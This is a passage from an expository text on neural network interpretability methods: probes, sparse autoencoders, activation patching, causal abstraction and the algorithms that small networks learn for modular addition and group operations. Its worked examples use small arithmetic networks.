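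### Probes and control tasks

Cluster analysis finds whatever groups are most prominent, whereas a *probe* looks for a property the analyst has chosen in advance. The analyst keeps the trained network's weights fixed and trains a small separate classifier to predict the property from the hidden activations. If the classifier can tell nouns from verbs in sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. Probes became a standard way of studying language models in the late 2010s.

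The probe might learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Bullinaria had already run into this problem. Bullinaria used a statistical method to find the direction that best separates long "i" from short "i". The method separated 160 examples perfectly, but it did equally well after Bullinaria split them into two groups at random. With 300 hidden units and only 160 examples, some direction will nearly always separate the groups. On all 511 examples, the real groups separated much better than random ones (0.98 against 0.61, where 1 is perfect), but the direction still failed on new made-up words that the network pronounced correctly.

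John Hewitt and Percy Liang turned this kind of comparison into a standard test in 2019. Their *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that got 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its 97% would be poor evidence about the model.

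The test changed some conclusions. In ELMo, a 2018 language model, probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they were much more selective on the second. So it was no longer clear which layer represented parts of speech better.

A control task guards against a probe that is too powerful. It does not answer Thornton's objection, because a selective probe may still detect a regularity that was already in the text. It also cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds.

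### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

With *sparse autoencoders*, researchers again look for structure without choosing it in advance. The method is based on the idea that a model can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own *direction*, or mix of activations. An autoencoder is a second network trained to reproduce the first one's activations. It has many more hidden units, called *latents*, than there are activations to reproduce, and training keeps most latents at zero for any given input. Each latent has a direction. To rebuild the activations, the autoencoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's activation and adds the results.

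Suppose a model has two units, each with an activation of 1.4, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder could represent these activations as 1.4 of the first latent plus 1.4 of the second, a total of 2.8, or as 2 of the third alone. A common training objective penalizes the total, which favors the single latent. Unlike clusters, latents can share an input, so a word can activate one latent for "French" and another for "city".

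Autoencoders can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model describe the text that activates a latent, then score the description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict where else the latent is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies with randomized weights. In many settings, the latents of the randomized copies scored about as well as those of the trained models, even though the copies had learned nothing. Scores dropped to near chance only when a word's starting numbers changed every time the word appeared. This result is a stronger form of Thornton's objection. Critics have since compared such findings to a brain scan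 that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon.

A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network does anything useful with that word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words, or pieces of words, activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as expected of more abstract features. In random models, they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The usual score did not capture this difference.

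Other results also favor the method. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores did separate trained single-layer models from random ones, and in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones, which seems right.

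Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where it began. Its descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This result is less damning than it looks because 37 degrees is a lot of freedom. With over 2,000 units, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle apart, and turning a latent by 37 degrees can bring it much closer to any given feature. When the directions were fixed, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal one.

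Their test with artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew which features the data contained. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on these lists. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered nearly all of them. The other three accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, even the best kind recovered only 43%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong features.

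Korznikov and colleagues also tried to change the model's output by editing latents. They replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. Normal autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on these edits at most settings. Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, which is worse but far from useless. Such edits test whether the model uses the activations, but a successful edit does not by itself show that the analyst has found the right features.

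## Testing a higher-level account by intervening on the network

Replacing the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an internal activation to see how the output changes. Clustering and probing don't change activations, so they show only which activations occur with which inputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a tiny example of why this matters. A network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and has three hidden units:

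- The first contains *a* + *b*.
- The second contains *a* + *b* + *c*.
- The third contains *c*.

The output copies the second unit, and the other two have no effect on it. A probe would still recover *a* + *b* perfectly from the first unit, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

### Removing and copying activations

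*Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. It is a more controlled version of the deliberate damage Clark had in mind. Setting the first unit to zero changes none of the network's answers, which refutes the analyst's account. Setting the second to zero makes every answer 0. This shows that the second unit matters, but not what it contains.

*Activation patching* gives more information. The analyst runs the network on a *source* input and records an activation, then runs it on a *base* input with the recorded activation in place of the usual one. The rest of the calculation continues as normal.

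Suppose we hypothesize that a network first computes S = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Copying S from the source run into the base run should therefore give 9 + 3 = 12.

In the network above, copying the first or third unit leaves the output at 6, and copying the second changes it to 15, so no unit behaves like S. A different network might have only two hidden units, one containing *a* + *b* and the other *c*, and add them at the output. Copying its first unit would give 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

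However, one successful swap is weak evidence. A third network might compute *b* + *c* first and then add *a*. Copying *b* + *c* from the source run also gives 12, since 1 + 11 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network gives 1 + 12 = 13.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such tests, covering both ablation and activation patching. The theory starts with an *alignment*, which matches each variable in a proposed algorithm to its own part of the network and specifies which activations correspond to which values. The account leaves out parts of the network that match no variable.

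The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

1. Intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms.
2. Translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms, and carry it out on the algorithm.

In the adding example, the first procedure copies an activation of 9 and reads the output. The second sets S to 9 and calculates 9 + 3. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two results does not by itself show where the network represents each variable, which is why the alignment is needed.

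If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs of base and source. A trained network will rarely match the algorithm on all of them. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, so 900 matches in 1,000 swaps would be an accuracy of 0.9. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing and this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

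The score can make an account look more accurate than it is. In a task with yes-or-no answers, about half of all swaps may come out right by chance. Some swaps should have no effect, so even a unit that the network ignores would pass. For example, (4, 5, 6) and (2, 7, 1) both give an S of 9. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on swaps that should change the output.

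Researchers tested BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found information about how two noun phrases were related at nearly every location tested, and subtracting the probes' accuracy on a control task made little difference. Swapping activations between inputs had the effect predicted by the higher-level account at only a few locations. BERT apparently didn't use most of the information in the form the probes found.

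### Searching for the variable

In the adding network that passed the test, S had a hidden unit to itself. In most networks, a variable may be spread over many units, each of which also carries part of something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that answers "true" only when its two inputs, *p* and *q*, are both 1. Its hidden units are:

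- A = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
- B = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The answer is "true" if A + B is more than 1.8. Take *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = *q* = 1 as the source. Copying *p* from the source should make both inputs 1 and the answer "true". But copying only A gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying only B gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the answer is still "false" in both cases.

The network does keep *p* and *q* separate, but in combinations of units. The combination 0.94A + 0.34B equals *p*, and 0.94B − 0.34A equals *q*. Copying the first combination and keeping the second makes A 0.60 and B 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". Using these combinations amounts to measuring the activations along axes rotated by 20 degrees.

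*Distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, and how many of the rotated dimensions the variable should occupy.
2. Rotate the activations from the base and source runs, and copy those dimensions from source to base.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

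The method leaves the network's own weights fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to use.

Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). They tested three algorithms, which differ in what they work out before the final step. These are the best scores in the network's first layer:

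| Worked out first | Learned rotation | Best group of whole units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| What the first object is | 0.52 | 0.50 |

All three algorithms give the right answer for every input, so testing outputs alone could not have distinguished them. The swaps ruled out the third, at least for rotations of this layer. The first two are compatible, since the second just describes less of the process. The researchers computed these scores on the same swaps they used to find the rotation, so new swaps would have been a harder test.

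Even a perfect score can leave doubt about what the copied part contains. In a second experiment, the researchers searched BERT for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and found a candidate with a score of 1.00. But a further search split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The candidate therefore recorded the two words, from which the rest of the network could work out whether one entailed the other. The same search found no such split in the network that compares pairs, which suggests that this network does represent whether the left pair matches.

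### Where the hypothesis comes from

The search looks for an algorithm's variables, but somebody has to propose the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

Geiger and colleagues suggest taking candidate accounts from linguistics and cognitive science. In their 2021 study of BERT, the candidates were simplified versions of the program that had labeled the training examples. These describe the task in far more detail than the examples and error measure from which BERT learned it. For many tasks no such program exists. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call the proposing of candidates "highly ad hoc" and say that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to find plausible ones.

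This brings back part of Marr's order. The network can still come first, but the analyst needs a theory of how the task could be done before testing it. Part of Clark's inversion remains, because tests on the trained network can prove the theory wrong. Cluster analysis is much less able to do this, because the analyst labels the clusters after seeing them.

### How complicated the map may be

A rotation is a simple map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. They assume that:

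- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as with text or digital images;
- no layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations;
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild for large networks. Roughly, the result holds because every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern. The map can then match "S from (4, 5, 6), *c* from (1, 2, 3)" to whatever activations make the network output 12. In that case the map does the addition, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network adds.

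The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also included untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as the maps. On the task of comparing pairs, the most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Bob gave the bill to", which should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. Yet the maps could match untrained models of every size to the algorithm perfectly.

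In practice, scores were low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data. The algorithm that first identifies one object still scored only about 50%, apparently because even these maps were not complex enough. Testing on unfamiliar inputs and on untrained networks can therefore expose some false matches.

A natural response is to allow only simple maps. With rotations, the score for the 410-million-weight model rose during training roughly in step with its ability to do the task, as one would hope. But this restriction depends on the assumption that networks store variables in a form that a rotation can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store sequences non-linearly, though it reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way. If such a model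 exists, a search limited to rotations could lead researchers to reject the correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

Simple maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested whether the language model Llama 3.1 has a variable for whether to carry a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, copying that variable from 18 + 11 = 29, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which needs one, should change the second answer to 81. Rotations alone could not find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map, which could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, made the swaps work well.

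Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map seems to have connected two unrelated directions in the activations. Activations along the first differ between sums with and without a carry, while changing those along the second raises or lowers the answer by ten. The swaps worked because the map used the first to change the second, which the model does not do by itself. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal is strong evidence but not proof.

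With the same kind of map, the researchers could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten. In a Pythia model, they made the gender of a sentence's subject affect whether the verb was singular or plural, as if "the woman" took "are". No competent model of English should have such a rule. They also proved that rotations alone can produce these false variables, though under stricter conditions. A high swap score is much better evidence if removing the same part of the network also damages its performance.

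### Comparing networks without stating the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks do a task in the same way, which is an easier question and doesn't require a candidate algorithm. They call this *interpretive equivalence*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This resembles Clark's idea of grouping networks by what they share, but the grouping doesn't depend on whether an analyst finds it interesting.

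The definition depends on how detailed the interpretations are. If an interpretation specifies only which outputs go with which inputs, every network that gets the answers right implements it, so the comparison cannot distinguish between those networks.

Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximate test:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. The variants should still use the original method.
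2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden activations into another's, and the reverse.
3. Ask whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants.

If the two networks use the same method, the answer in step 3 should be "yes" about half the time. The score, called *congruity*, is 1 when exactly half the answers are "yes" and 0 when all of them are. If 12 of 20 answers are "yes", the score is 0.8.

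Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same method had high congruity. Networks with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting method averaged 0.01. Congruity therefore reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

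Sun and Toneva then compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an older family of language models, on the task of completing sentences like the one about Ann and Bob. Earlier researchers had concluded that models within each family use the same circuit for this task and that the two families use different ones. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

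A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not when it was an article or a preposition. This suggests that predicting the grammar-dependent tokens is similar to naming parts of speech, but it doesn't specify the algorithm GPT-2 uses to predict them.

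The test needs less prior knowledge than a search for a stated algorithm, but still needs some. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were unimportant, and for the sentence-completion task they relied on circuits that others had already found. The comparison also relies on how similar activations are, which Braun and colleagues found can be misleading. Sun and Toneva prove limits on how different two interpretations can be when the activations are similar, but those limits loosen as the interpretations leave out more detail.

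The practical benefit is that researchers could study a small network in place of a large one. On the sentence-completion task, the results suggest that an explanation of the 160-million-weight Pythia model would also apply to the 2.8-billion-weight one, though researchers would still have to explain the smaller model.

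## Networks trained on modular addition and group operations

The small networks that researchers have explained most thoroughly perform modular addition. They output (*a* + *b*) mod *p*, the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. Clocks work the same way, with *p* = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. "Output (*a* + *b*) mod *p*" is about as thin as a specification can be, since a table of sums specifies the task completely without hinting at a method.

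### A network that generalizes late

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They gave the network each number as a *one-hot* encoding, a row of 113 input units with only one switched on. Like Elman's encoding of words, this makes no two numbers more alike than any other two, so any waves an analyst finds in the network cannot have come from the encoding, whereas with FoNE they could.

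The researchers trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and held back the rest. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 hidden units. Training included *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalization *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

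### Adding by rotating

The method that Nanda and colleagues recovered places the numbers around a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. On an ordinary clock, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each number is 30 degrees further round than the last. With *k* = 5, each step is 150 degrees. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and convert *b* in the same way.
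2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

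A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*, so the network does not have to subtract *p*.

Take 10 + 3 on the clock, with *k* = 1. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Step 2 gives:

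- cosine of the sum: 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
- sine of the sum: −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the angle for 1. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1. The answer 2, at 60 degrees, scores 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer scores highest, but 0.87 is close to 1, and with 113 numbers on the circle the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. Using more frequencies widens the gap. If we add *k* = 5, the answer 2 scores cos(150°) = −0.87 at that frequency, so its total over the two frequencies is 0, while the right answer's total is 2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 3 and 11, now each have a total of 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would have a total of 5 and the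 answer one higher would have a total of about −2.

### The evidence for the rotation algorithm

A Fourier transform expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each wave. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the network's *embedding*, the learned table that converts each input number into a list of activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and later parts of the network used five of these. The attention heads and hidden units were periodic too.

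Such patterns are suggestive, but as with clusters, an analyst could find them in a network that does not use them. The stronger evidence came from replacing parts of the network with the formulas:

- One frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in each of 433 hidden units. Replacing the activations of all 433 with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.
- A sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Using this sum in place of the real scores *lowered* the loss on new pairs, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
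- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores did serious damage, but removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

The researchers did not swap intermediate values between inputs, as a test of causal abstraction would. But their description outperforms the network, so it evidently captures the useful part of the network, and what it leaves out was mostly hurting performance.

Knowing the five frequencies also allowed them to look back over the training run. They defined *restricted loss*, which measures how well the network does with only those frequencies, and *excluded loss*, which measures how well it does on its training pairs without them. Together these divided training into three phases:

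- **Memorization**, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the rotation algorithm. Its accuracy on new pairs barely moved.
- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. Weight decay removed the memorized sums, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

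The general method developed gradually and was largely in place before the sudden improvement. Weight decay favored it because it needed smaller weights than memorization did. Without weight decay or similar regularization, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data they generalized without delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes competition between a generalizing circuit and a memorizing one, on the hypothesis that no other kind of circuit matters much for the loss on this task.

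Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen.

### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a modest change in design changes the algorithm a transformer learns for modular addition. They compared two one-layer transformers with *p* = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gave both numbers the same weight whatever they were. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles. The one with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, which they call the *clock*, while the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they call the *pizza*.

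The pizza algorithm averages the positions of *a* and *b* on a circle, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 6 + 7, 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 all have the answer 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, or from the pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

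The midpoint's distance from the center is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and this distance multiplies every score:

- Clock score: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza score: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor does not depend on *c*, so it never changes which answer has the highest score unless it is zero. But it makes some sums much easier than others. For the right answer on a 12-hour clock, with one frequency, the scores are:

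| Sum | Gap between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the center. Because the center lies on every line, a single pizza circle cannot add them.

The score of the right answer should therefore depend on the gap between the two numbers in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues tested this by measuring *distance irrelevance*, which is near 0 if the gap explains nearly all the variation in that score. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. A pizza network also needs only the sum of the two positions, so a small shift in a given direction should affect the scores equally whichever number's position is shifted.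 In a second test, these effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary-attention one.

They also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the clock. With one circle, the network got only 33% of sums right, failing at particular gaps between the two numbers being added, as predicted. With three circles it got 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

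The clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines, which attention makes possible because it multiplies activations by amounts that depend on the input. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two hidden units can compute together. One passes on *x* when *x* is positive, and the other passes on −*x* when *x* is negative. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Near the boundary, a network might use both algorithms.

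However, most of their successful networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. In the others, the embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work. Even for modular addition, then, the architecture has a large influence on the method a network learns.

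### One abstract algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms both carry out the same, more abstract procedure. They base this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add on a 12-hour clock using a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock. The sum 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. Only 1 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each list is a *coset*, here a set of numbers that share a remainder.

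A clock with a prime number of positions, such as 59 or 113, can't be split into smaller clocks, so the theorem cannot apply exactly, but a wave can come close. With 66 numbers and a hidden unit that follows a wave of frequency 11, moving six numbers along takes the wave through 6 × 11/66 = 1 complete turn, so 0, 6, 12, 18 and so on produce the same activation and form a coset. With 67 numbers, the same move covers only 66/67 of a turn, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 produce slightly different activations, and the similarity fades with distance. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an *approximate coset*.

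In McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm, a network has a few frequencies, and for each one it has hidden units that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. Each frequency rules out many wrong answers, and together they leave only the correct one. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows with the logarithm of *p*, so squaring *p* roughly doubles it. In their experiments, the number grew at about this rate for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

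They compare the abstract algorithm to a standard graph search algorithm, which a programmer can implement with a queue or a linked list. The compiled programs differ, but a computer scientist would say that both run the same search. Their claim that networks share this algorithm therefore covers which inputs the hidden units respond to and how the frequencies combine. It does not cover how the network combines *a* and *b*, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

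The evidence for agreement at this level is good. McCracken and colleagues took networks without attention, one to four layers deep, and replaced their units with simple waves or sums of waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In transformers this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed the product terms found in the clock. When *p* was 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

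This is close to what Clark wanted from a competence model, a class of algorithms that share the important properties. But somebody who knew only the abstract algorithm could not predict that a one-circle pizza network would fail on 10 + 4; they would need the less abstract account. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) makes a similar proposal in geometric terms. A pair of numbers is a pair of angles, which together specify a point on the surface of a doughnut. The hypothesis is that all these networks map that surface to the same circle through different intermediate shapes.

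McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses about *p*/2 frequencies, the maximum possible, but a network with a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding uses only a few. They were the first to identify these additions as the cause of the drop, but they could not explain why the additions have this effect.

### From sums to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be performed one after another and undone. Turning a clock hand by some number of hours is such an operation, and so is shuffling cards. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, including leaving them alone. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same result as some single shuffle, and every shuffle can be reversed by a shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two in a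 row of three turns ABC into BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

Researchers have trained networks to take two of the 120 shuffles, again encoded as one-hot vectors, and output the single shuffle that combines them. The researchers have disagreed about what the networks learned.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. In their account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),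 so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

For five cards, the representation that mattered most scores an answer by the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer one swap away has three cards right and scores 2. This score, together with another that depends on whether a shuffle takes an odd or an even number of swaps, accounted for 85% of the variation in the main network's outputs. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the product matrix for card positions raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.6, which is worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found the same kind of structure in networks trained on seven groups, though which representations a network used, and how many, depended on the random seed.

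Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but came to a different conclusion. They found that most hidden units tracked cosets, which here are sets of shuffles such as "all those that move the card in place 5 to place 1". Apart from the odd-or-even distinction, they found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices.

A combined shuffle does this only if the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to some place, and the second moves the card in that same place to place 1. In Stander and colleagues' example, a hidden unit receives one number from each shuffle, depending on what this intermediate place is:

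| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| From the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second collects from place 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second instead leaves the card in place 1 where it is, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, and the unit becomes active. So when the unit is active, the answer is *not* in the set. The answer is also outside the set when the sum is negative, but the unit then outputs 0, so other units with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. With 25 sets, one for each combination of starting and finishing place, the network can identify any shuffle.

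To find out which sets the units tracked, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 *subgroups* (smaller groups contained within a group) of the five-card group and all 1,455 of the six-card group. They then tried interventions inspired by causal abstraction on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the cancellation requires. Replacing the units' usual rule with an absolute value, so that a unit also responds to negative sums, cut the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that there is no reason to expect if the networks multiply matrices.

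The outputs could not settle the dispute. Counting the sets that an answer shares with the right answer gives the number of cards in the right place, and the matrix comparison gives the same number minus one.

### Reconciling matrices and cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the earlier accounts by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues described real properties of single hidden units but did not explain how the units combine. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the units carry out a multiplication. Many choices of weights would satisfy Stander and colleagues' description, including some that would perform badly.

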